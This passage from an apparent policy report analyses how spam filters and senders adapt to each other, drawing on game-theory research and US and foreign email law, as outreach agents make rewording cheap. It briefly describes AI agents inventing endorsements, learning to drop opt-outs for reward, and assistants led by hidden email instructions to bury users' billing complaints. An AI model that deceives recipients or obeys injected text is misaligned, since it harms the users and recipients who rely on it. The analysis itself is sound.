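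They tried the method on the two Hotmail-trained filters from their study of good words. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and it never took more than 50% more. When choosing from 1,000 common words, the sender typically needed about 25,000 tests against the naive Bayes filter and 10,000 against the maximum entropy filter. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the sender needed 261,000 and 119,000. Between a sixth and just over a quarter of runs failed at the start because the sender couldn't find a word that changed the filter's decision.

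With the 100 test mailboxes from the earlier example, 10,000 tests would cost $270 and take three or four days, while 261,000 would cost about $7,000 and take about three months. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a sender learns about a filter stays useful over time. If the provider retrains the filter often, the longer search looks like a waste of money.

### When the provider moves first

A sender can usually test a filter before sending a campaign, so it makes sense to model the provider as moving first. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the provider commits to the filter that will work best after senders have seen it and adapted. Because the senders are after profit and don't set out to make the filter fail, a provider that prepares for the worst possible attack will be stricter than it needs to be.

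*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same order of moves to anyone who wants a favourable decision, whether or not they are honest. In its opening example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books.

Hardt and colleagues modeled people who change what a classifier measures whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. They showed that, for a natural class of cost functions, the best classifier scores people by how hard their features are to acquire and sets the threshold high enough to allow for gaming. It gives no weight to features that anyone can change for free.

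This suggests that email providers should rely less on wording, which is easy to change, and more on a sender's record, which takes time to build.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) keeps the same order of moves and, because of this difficulty, also considers classifiers that are only locally optimal.

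### Who pays when the threshold rises

In this invented example, a filter gives higher scores to messages that look more wanted and delivers those that score at least 10. There are six groups of 100 senders, and each sender sends one message. Three groups send unwanted messages, which score 5, 8 and 9, and three send wanted messages, which score 11, 12 and 14. The filter therefore makes no mistakes until someone adapts.

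Every sender gains 3 units from delivery and loses 1 unit for each point that rewording adds to a message's score. Senders will therefore reword a message that is up to 3 points short, though at exactly 3 points they only break even.

| | Unwanted messages delivered | Wanted messages delivered | Spent by unwanted senders | Spent by wanted senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 10, no rewording | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
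| Threshold 10, with rewording | 200 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Threshold 13, with rewording | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

At a threshold of 10, the unwanted senders who score 8 and 9 reword their messages and get in. Raising the threshold to 13 keeps them out, because even a score of 9 is now 4 points short. But the wanted senders who score 11 and 12 now have to reword their messages too. The filter is as accurate as it was at the start, and the people it was meant to let through are paying for that accuracy. (The two totals of 300 match only because of the scores in the example.)

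*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this. It defines social burden as the average amount that deserving people would have to spend to be accepted. For a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger social burden. Milli and colleagues recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes. At a threshold of 11.5, for example, 100 unwanted messages get in, and the wanted senders spend only 50 units.

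They also found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the classifier gets more accurate. Suppose that rewording costs wanted senders 2 units per point, perhaps because they are tenants or small charities who write their own emails. At a threshold of 13, those who score 11 would have to spend 4 units on a delivery worth 3, so they don't reword, and 100 wanted messages are not delivered.

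The social burden in this case is 2 units per wanted sender, up from 1. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts only the effort that qualified people actually spend. By that measure, the figure falls from 1 unit to 0.67, because the senders who gave up spent nothing. Anyone judging a filter this way could think it had improved when some honest senders had simply stopped trying.

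### Better targeting and better disguise

All the rewording in the example is wasteful, because nobody wants the messages any more than before. But some adaptation is useful. Suppose the senders who score 8 could spend 2 units on removing uninterested people from their lists, making their mail welcome enough to deserve a score of 10. They would then pass the original threshold, and recipients would be better off.

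At a threshold of 13, the same improvement still leaves them 3 points short, so they gain nothing from it. A threshold high enough to stop disguises can therefore also discourage modest improvements. Keeping the threshold at 10 doesn't solve the problem, because rewording costs the same as targeting and gets the same result. To favour targeting, the provider has to measure something that better targeting improves but rewording doesn't change. The complaint rate comes fairly close, except when recipients don't notice that a greeting is false.

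These models leave out changes that bring real improvement. Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by what people were like before they adapted, so a family that buys books and reads them counts as gaming the classifier just as much as a family that leaves them in the attic. Brückner and Scheffer assume that spam remains spam however the sender changes it. The models can predict how much senders will disguise their mail in response to a filter, but they can't be used to test the view that filters push senders towards mail people want.

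### An unpredictable threshold

A provider could also make the threshold unpredictable. Suppose it sets the threshold for each message at 10 or 13 with equal probability. Raising a score from 8 to 10 costs 2 units but gives only a half chance of delivery, worth 1.5, so senders who score 8 stop rewording their messages. Those who score 9 still reword, and half of their messages are delivered. Among the wanted senders, those who score 11 lose half of their messages because raising their scores to 13 would cost too much.

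Overall, 50 unwanted messages get in, 50 wanted ones don't, and senders use 200 units of effort on rewording instead of 300. The coin toss leads to less wasted effort than a fixed threshold of 13, but more mistakes.

A fixed threshold works this well only if the provider sticks to it. Once unwanted senders have given up, the provider may be tempted to go back to 10 to spare the wanted senders, and the unwanted ones will start rewording again. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio studied a game in which neither side commits in advance. They found that the defender generally has to randomise, but can do so by mixing simple thresholds. These thresholds apply to how profitable a message would be for an attacker, so the most profitable kinds face the highest chance of detection. The attacker's best reply is to imitate normal behaviour,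 but only the most profitable kinds.

This is very hard to apply to spam filters because the model assumes that attackers keep their immediate gain even when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. The model may better describe sender reputation, where a message reaches people first and the sender loses the domain later.

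Researchers also disagree about how much a filter should randomise. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy tends to be either to choose uniformly at random or not to randomise at all. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) lets the spammer randomise as well. For a common type of filter, it proves that an equilibrium exists but not that it is unique.

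Randomness also means that a sender learns little from a single test message. The message may have got through by chance, so the sender has to test each version several times. Lowd and Meek left open how well their method would work against such a filter. The drawback of randomness is that the provider would have to tell a customer that the filter blocked an important email by chance.

### What outreach agents change

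The most predictable effect of outreach agents is that messages become easier to change. In the invented example, if rewording takes half a unit per point, all 300 unwanted messages get past a threshold of 10. The provider has to raise the threshold to 16 to keep them out, and the wanted senders then spend 550 units instead of 300.

The reason is that the provider has to make disguise cost an unwanted sender at least as much as delivery is worth. If each point costs *c*, the threshold has to rise by 3/*c* points. A wanted sender who started *d* points above the old threshold then spends 3 − *c* × *d* to reach the new one, or nothing if that is negative. As *c* approaches zero, the value of the head start shrinks to zero, and wanted senders spend almost the full 3 units that delivery is worth to them. A price on attention could deter the same unwanted senders, and somebody would receive the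 money.

Wanted senders who don't use agents fare worse. If rewording still costs them 1 unit per point, a threshold of 16 shuts out the 200 who score 11 or 12. A provider would probably accept some unwanted mail rather than set the threshold that high, or stop scoring the text and use something that agents haven't made easier to produce, such as a long sending record. That would put new senders at a disadvantage, because they don't have one.

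In Brückner and Scheffer's model, spammers disguised their messages much more when the penalty for editing was lower. They changed fewer than two words per message at the highest penalty tried and about 32 at the lowest. In wanted messages, the number of changed words rose from almost none to three. These figures were calculated from the model, not observed in real senders.

Agents speed up testing less than they speed up writing, because the sender still has to find out whether each variant reaches the inbox. Lowd and Meek suggested running tests in parallel, which a vendor with access to many customers' mailboxes could easily do.

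Most of these games have one sender, or one combined group of senders, playing against one provider. Brückner and Scheffer treated all senders as one player, which was a crude simplification in 2011. It may be more realistic now that many outreach agents run on the same few language models and could respond to a new filter in similar ways. The word cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found would then affect all of them at once, because a phrase that thousands of agents adopt in the same week soon becomes a sign of spam. Each sender would still have a reason to use a new phrase before the others do.

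If providers share what they learn from their gatekeepers, tricks could stop working sooner, because a sender caught by one provider would have trouble with the others. The Heatwave blocklist already works somewhat like this for faked engagement. But if sharing makes the filters more alike, a disguise that works on one is more likely to work on all of them, so even a difficult search for one becomes worthwhile. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether providers share evidence about senders or copy each other's filters.

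### Tests on real mail

Brückner and Scheffer ran the most realistic of these tests. They used about 480,000 emails from four collections, the longest covering seven years. They trained each filter on 400 early messages and tested it on mail that arrived later. One of their leader-follower filters did significantly better than a standard filter in 69 of 80 comparisons and worse in 6. It did better than a filter based on simultaneous choices in 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference.

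The advantage was small in a collection that covered only three months, which makes sense if spammers need time to change their methods. It also shrank as the filters received more training data, so a provider with billions of messages might gain much less.

The test used real spam sent later, but its senders were responding to the filters of their day and had never encountered Brückner and Scheffer's. It shows that a filter designed with future changes in mind stays accurate for longer, but not how spammers would have responded to that filter or whether the two sides would have stopped adapting.

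The evidence for the other predictions comes from settings less like real email. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on real mail but simulated the sender. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian recommendation site Apontador, and simulated attempts to game the classifier. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged the effort it took.

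Milli and colleagues used credit scores to illustrate the burden on deserving people. If the same happens in email, a stricter filter should make honest senders work harder to get through and should drive some of them away. A provider could check part of this by asking recipients which diverted messages they had wanted.

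## What CAN-SPAM forbids and how it is enforced

In the game-theory models, a sender who disguises a message risks only wasted effort, but real senders can also be fined. A large enough fine would make manipulation unprofitable even where filters miss it, but only if the law covers the tactics an outreach agent learns and someone enforces it.

### What a commercial email must contain

CAN-SPAM, whose text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), applies to email whose primary purpose is to advertise a commercial product or service. The main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC. The FTC's guide for businesses explains that the Act covers individual messages as well as bulk mail and makes no exception for mail between companies. Senders don't need consent in advance, as Venable's *Advertising Law Tool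 Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms. An agent may therefore write to any stranger, and keep writing until the stranger opts out, if each message meets these conditions:

- The header, which includes the From line, the sending domain and the routing details, must not be materially false or misleading.
- The subject line must not be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about an important fact concerning the message's contents.
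- The message must make clear that it is an advertisement.
- It must give the sender's postal address.
- It must explain how to opt out. The opt-out has to work for at least 30 days, and the sender has 10 business days to act on a request.

Razzlo's agent promised JayJay that it would send no follow-up messages, but such a promise doesn't replace a working opt-out.

Senders can choose how to identify a message as an advertisement, because the Act bars the FTC from requiring specific words for this purpose. Filters therefore cannot rely on a standard label, such as "ADV" in every subject line, to recognise lawful advertising, and have to use other evidence.

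Some unsolicited outreach falls outside these rules. A charity's appeal for donations usually doesn't advertise a commercial product, so most of the duties probably don't apply to it. A publicist's pitch to a reporter is harder to classify, because it promotes a product without asking the reporter to buy anything.

### Harvested addresses and false identities

Outreach agents often collect addresses from websites or guess them from people's names. Under the Act, neither practice is a violation if the email itself is lawful, but both can make an unlawful email a more serious violation. Automated collection does so only if the website carried a notice that its operator would not share addresses for mailing, and the sender knew or should have known this. Guessing does so when software generates many possible addresses by combining names, letters or numbers. The FTC's guide lists harvesting addresses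 from websites among the practices that carry criminal penalties, but the Act treats it as a possible reason for a longer sentence when someone has committed a separate email crime.

Similarly, using scripts to register multiple email accounts violates the Act only if the accounts are for sending mail that breaks another of its rules, so an agent can open 100 mailboxes to send lawful sales email.

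Using false identities is riskier for the sender. The criminal statute in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to register two or more domains, or five or more email accounts, under a materially false identity and then intentionally send multiple commercial emails from them. FindLaw's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* defines "multiple" as more than 100 messages in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The maximum sentence rises to three years in prison if the offender falsified 10 or more domain registrations or sent more than 2,500 messages in a day.

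In the earlier example, a sender spread one mailing over 50 domains. Registering them all in the company's real name would not break this law, but registering them to invented people could lead to a prison sentence. The crime requires a person to act knowingly, so if an agent made up the names without anyone's knowledge, prosecutors would have trouble finding a person to charge.

### Four things an agent might learn

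The table shows how US law treats four tactics that could increase inbox placement or replies, assuming each message otherwise meets the Act's requirements.

| Tactic | CAN-SPAM | Other US law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a truthful message to pass a filter | Lawful | Lawful |
| Inventing an endorsement in the body | Not covered | Probably deceptive under the FTC Act |
| Using a misleading subject line | Unlawful if the sender knew or should have known | Some states allow recipients to sue |
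| Rotating domains registered under a real name | Probably lawful | Not in itself unlawful under California's header rule |

The clearest gap in CAN-SPAM is that a company may choose every word in the body of an email to get past a filter. The Act's test for a misleading header includes hiding information that a provider needs to identify the sender, but the Act has no similar rule for the body.

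Rewording an email can still violate the law if it removes required content, such as a postal address or an opt-out notice. A filter might treat either one as a sign of bulk mail, and an agent rewarded for inbox placement could then learn to leave them out.

The Act also has no general ban on false statements in the body of a message. The FTC's guide says misleading claims about products may instead break Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A sales agent that invented an endorsement, as the agents in the AI Village emails did, would probably break that law because endorsements can affect whether people buy.

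It is less clear whether the greeting in the invented campaign, "Good to see you again last month", would be illegal. It appears in the body, so CAN-SPAM's rule on subject lines doesn't cover it. Under Section 5, the company could argue that the greeting made people reply but didn't affect their decision to buy. The FTC could answer that the company wanted replies and got them by lying. CAN-SPAM would be much more likely to apply if the same words were in the subject line.

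Liability for a misleading subject line found by testing depends mainly on what the company knew. The Act covers actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Suppose software tests 26 subject lines overnight and keeps one that begins with "Re:", although there was no earlier conversation. Even if nobody at the company read it, it is in the company's test results, so a court could reasonably find that the company should have known. No court appears to have ruled on a subject line that software selected this way.

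The best-known case on rotating domains is the California Supreme Court's *Kleffman v. Vonage* (2010). Craig Kleffman received 11 advertisements for Vonage's phone service from 11 domains with names such as "countryfolkgospel" and "ourgossipfrom". He argued that the only reason to use so many nonsensical names was to get past spam filters. The court held that, even if this was the purpose, the practice did not violate California's ban on misrepresented header information, because every domain was real and traceable to Vonage's marketing agent.

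The court was interpreting California's law, which forbids "misrepresented" headers, whereas CAN-SPAM forbids "materially misleading" ones. The court treated "misleading" as a broader term, so a federal court could be stricter, although the Act protects a From line that accurately identifies someone responsible for the message. Every address that sent Kleffman's emails also contained the words "GreatCallRates", which gave the filters and recipients a clue.

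Later California rulings added a limit. The ESPC, an email industry group, summarised them in 2014 as allowing a header that doesn't name the sender as long as the email itself does. Venable reports that plaintiffs are now suing over domains registered through services that hide the owner's name, and that California allows damages of up to $1,000 per email.

An opt-out also still applies when the sender switches domains, because under CAN-SPAM the recipient opts out of mail from the company whose product is on offer. A company that keeps a separate opt-out list for each of its 50 domains will soon break the law by emailing someone from one domain after they opted out at another.

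### Responsibility for wording nobody chose

A company is responsible for its outreach even if an agent wrote it. The Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a message, either by sending it or by procuring it, which means intentionally paying or inducing another person to send it on their behalf. More than one person can initiate the same message. In a post about compliance training, the FTC calls this "360º liability" and warns that hiring an email marketer doesn't remove it.

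Whether the vendor is also liable may depend on who finds the recipients. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", the automatic handling of a message for which another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. A service that delivers a customer's email to the customer's own list fits this description. A vendor whose agent finds the recipients and writes to them does much more, so it could count as an initiator too. The vendor might argue that the customer identified the recipients by telling the agent what kind of company to look for. Liability could also depend on whether the customer or the vendor runs the agent.

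The FTC can obtain an order against misleading subject lines without proving what anyone knew. To collect a civil penalty, it has to show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. State attorneys general have to show similar knowledge of the violation to win damages.

This gives a company some reason not to look too closely at what its agent writes. But ignorance is a risky defence for a company that chose the reward, keeps the test results and could have read the winning email, and it becomes much weaker after the first complaint. Courts may also reduce damages in suits by states and providers if the defendant made commercially reasonable efforts to prevent violations, so having someone check the agent's messages could save the company money.

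A business that benefits from advertising emails with false headers can be liable if it should have known about them and took no reasonable action to prevent or report them. A company therefore can't safely ignore how its outreach agent identifies itself.

### Who can sue

Recipients can't sue under CAN-SPAM. The Act relies on public authorities and on internet access providers, a category that can include mailbox providers.

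| Who can act | Maximum for each unlawful email | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | $53,088 | None |
| State attorneys general | $250 | $2 million, except for false headers |
| Internet access providers | $100 for false headers, $25 for other violations | $1 million, except for false headers |

States and providers can claim their actual losses if these are higher than the statutory damages. Courts can triple the damages for wilful violations or aggravating practices such as harvesting email addresses. Bank regulators and several other agencies enforce the Act in their own industries, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations.

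The FTC's maximum penalty normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled this year's increase because a lapse in government funding had left no price data for October 2025. The maximum for 10,000 unlawful emails is therefore still about $531 million, far more than the FTC has ever obtained.

### What enforcers have won

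In August 2024, the FTC announced a $2.95 million penalty against the security camera company Verkada, the largest it had obtained under CAN-SPAM. The FTC alleged that Verkada sent more than 30 million commercial emails over three years, left out its postal address and a way to opt out, and ignored requests to unsubscribe. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* calls this "pretty classic spamming conduct". The vendor Adaptive Security's guide *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (August 2026) still lists the penalty as the record.

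Verkada was emailing prospective customers, so its emails were close to sales outreach. But the FTC's complaint was largely about poor security that had let a hacker watch patients through Verkada's cameras. The emails alone might not have led to a case.

In 2023 a unit of the credit bureau Experian agreed to pay $650,000, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Fines Experian Unit for Spamming Consumers* (2023). The violation was again the lack of a proper way to opt out, this time from advertising the company sent to people who had signed up to freeze or manage their credit information.

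The criminal case closest to filter evasion involved the marketing company Adconion. Its employees forged letters to take control of more than 500,000 of other organisations' internet addresses, because filters had not yet linged those addresses to spam. IRS's *Spammers plead guilty, company forfeits $4.9 million* (2022) reports that the employees sent over 10 billion emails from these addresses. Five people pleaded guilty, including three Adconion employees, and the company forfeited $4,939,526. In exchange for pleas to lesser charges, the three employees agreed to 100 hours of community service and fines of up to $100,000 each.

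Prosecutors described getting past spam filters as part of the defendants' jobs, but their crime was claiming addresses that belonged to someone else. The conduct ended in 2014, charges followed in 2018, and the three employees pleaded guilty in 2022. A sender that changes domains every month could run dozens of campaigns in those eight years.

Another spammer, Timothy Livingston, received a much harsher sentence. The Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced for Hacking, Spamming Scheme that Used Stolen Email Accounts* reports that he got 48 months in prison for a scheme that made more than $1.3 million. He had hijacked other people's email accounts and also pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, so his sentence is weak evidence of the risk to a company using its own accounts.

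There appears to be no public CAN-SPAM case about an AI outreach agent. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes the closest recent action. In May 2026, three companies agreed to pay about $930,000 in total over an advertising service that they said used AI to listen to consumers' conversations. The FTC alleged that the service instead relied on resold email lists. The agency brought the case under the FTC Act, and the alleged lies were about the service itself, including a claim that consumers had agreed to the listening.

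CAN-SPAM enforcement actions are rare, as Spam Resource (2024) noted after the Verkada settlement. The FTC has been much more active against unwanted phone calls. The FTC (2026) told Congress that it had brought 175 telemarketing cases and collected nearly $400 million.

### Washington's subject-line lawsuits

Recipients can't sue under CAN-SPAM, but state law can give them that right. The Act overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception. A state can therefore ban misleading subject lines but can't require consent for marketing email.

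Washington has such a ban. Shoppers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy over subject lines that allegedly misstated how long sales would last. The company argued that the law covered only subject lines that hide the fact that a message is an advertisement. The Washington Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (April 2025). The ban covers any false or misleading information in the subject line, according to K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits* (2025). Damages at the time were $500 per email.

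Cooley's *Washington's CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits in the year after the decision, compared with eight in the previous two decades. Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 class actions by the time the state changed the law. Both law firms advise businesses, and Morgan Lewis describes some of the marketing at issue as innocuous.

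Since 11 June 2026, damages have been $100 per email. BakerHostetler's *Some Relief for the Re Line* explains that liability now also depends on whether the sender knew, or reasonably should have known, that the subject line was misleading. This applies to every suit filed after that date, even if the emails are older. Plaintiffs had argued that the previous version required no proof of knowledge, which would have made a company liable for a misleading subject line that its software came up with on its own.

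### Whether the fines outweigh the gain

If the false greeting in the invented campaign were moved to the subject line and worked just as well there, it would bring in 8.5 cents more per message than the truthful reworded version, assuming each reply is worth $5. Verkada's fine came to a little under 10 cents per email, so a fine at that rate would cancel the gain if every offender paid it.

Almost no offenders pay a fine. If one in 100 did, the fine would have to be $8.50 per email to deter them, more than 80 times Verkada's rate. That is a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, so raising the maximum would do little to strengthen the law. Catching more offenders, or fining them closer to the current maximum, would do much more.

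Washington's law is a bigger threat in theory. The state has about 2.3% of the US population, so perhaps 230 of the 10,000 copies would go there. At $100 each, damages would be $23,000, while the misleading subject line earns the company only $850 extra across the whole country. About a 1 in 27 chance of having to pay would cancel that gain. But a retailer that reaches a million people in Washington is a much better target for a class action than a small company that reaches 230, so the law probably discourages large advertisers more than the companies most likely to use outreach agents.

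Existing enforcement plausibly encourages established companies to include an opt-out and a postal address. Anyone who receives an email can see whether these are missing, and the FTC's cases against Verkada and Experian both relied on such omissions. But an invented endorsement looks the same as a real one, and a recipient who believes it won't report it to the FTC.

There is little evidence about how much CAN-SPAM has changed senders' behaviour. Congress wrote in 2003 that more than half of all email was unsolicited advertising, most of it deceptive in some way. Later changes in that share are a poor measure of the law's effect, because better filters could have caused them and much unsolicited advertising is lawful. Washington's experience shows that damages for individual recipients can produce many more lawsuits, but the number of lawsuits doesn't measure whether subject lines have become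 more honest.

### Countries that require consent

In much of the world, the first unsolicited email can be illegal even if it is honest. The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing email to individuals, but companies may write to existing customers about similar products if they offer an opt-out each time. EU countries set their own rules for mail to businesses, and Germany generally requires consent for that mail too.

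The UK has similar rules for individuals, including sole traders, but lets marketers email companies without consent. European and British data protection law also applies when an agent gathers information about a named person, even at a work address.

Canada's anti-spam law covers business mail and allows penalties of up to C$10 million per violation for an organisation. It treats consent as implied if someone has openly published their address without refusing marketing and the message is relevant to their work. An agent that reads a website carefully before writing may therefore satisfy Canadian law where a generic mass mailing would not. Under US law, relevance does not affect whether an email is lawful.

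Where the law requires consent, an agent can't make an unlawful email lawful by rewording it. The agent has to know whom it may contact, and an email address often doesn't show which country the recipient lives in. A reward based on replies gives the agent no reason to find out. Stricter rules don't guarantee stricter enforcement, though, and a regulator may have difficulty collecting a fine from a small sender in another country.

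### What gatekeepers may block

Complying with CAN-SPAM does not give a sender the right to reach the inbox. The Act does not change whether providers may refuse mail under other laws, which give them a lot of freedom to do so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects providers when they block, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. Google can therefore enforce its own complaint limits against senders who have broken no law.

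The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned this freedom in the case of political email. In August 2025 he wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, about reports that Gmail sent Republican fundraising emails to spam while delivering similar Democratic ones. He warned that partisan filtering could violate the FTC Act if it kept people from receiving messages they expected or from donating as they wished. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether users mark messages as spam, and treat all political views alike.

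The letter was a warning and established no new rule. A federal district court had already dismissed a Republican National Committee lawsuit over the same issue. CAN-SPAM wouldn't settle the dispute, because political appeals aren't commercial email. Still, a provider that expects political trouble might filter some senders less strictly, and other senders could benefit from looking more like them.

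The law is less settled for AI assistants. A filter that rejects a message clearly declines to handle it, but this is less clear when an assistant delivers the message and leaves it out of a summary. If a summary misstates a sender's offer, the assistant's company has produced the false statement, so Section 230's protection against liability for other people's content may not apply.

Users might have a stronger claim than senders. In one of the experiments on assistants, hidden instructions led some models to bury billing complaints that their user needed to see. If a real provider did this while promising to show users their important mail, the promise could be deceptive under the FTC Act.
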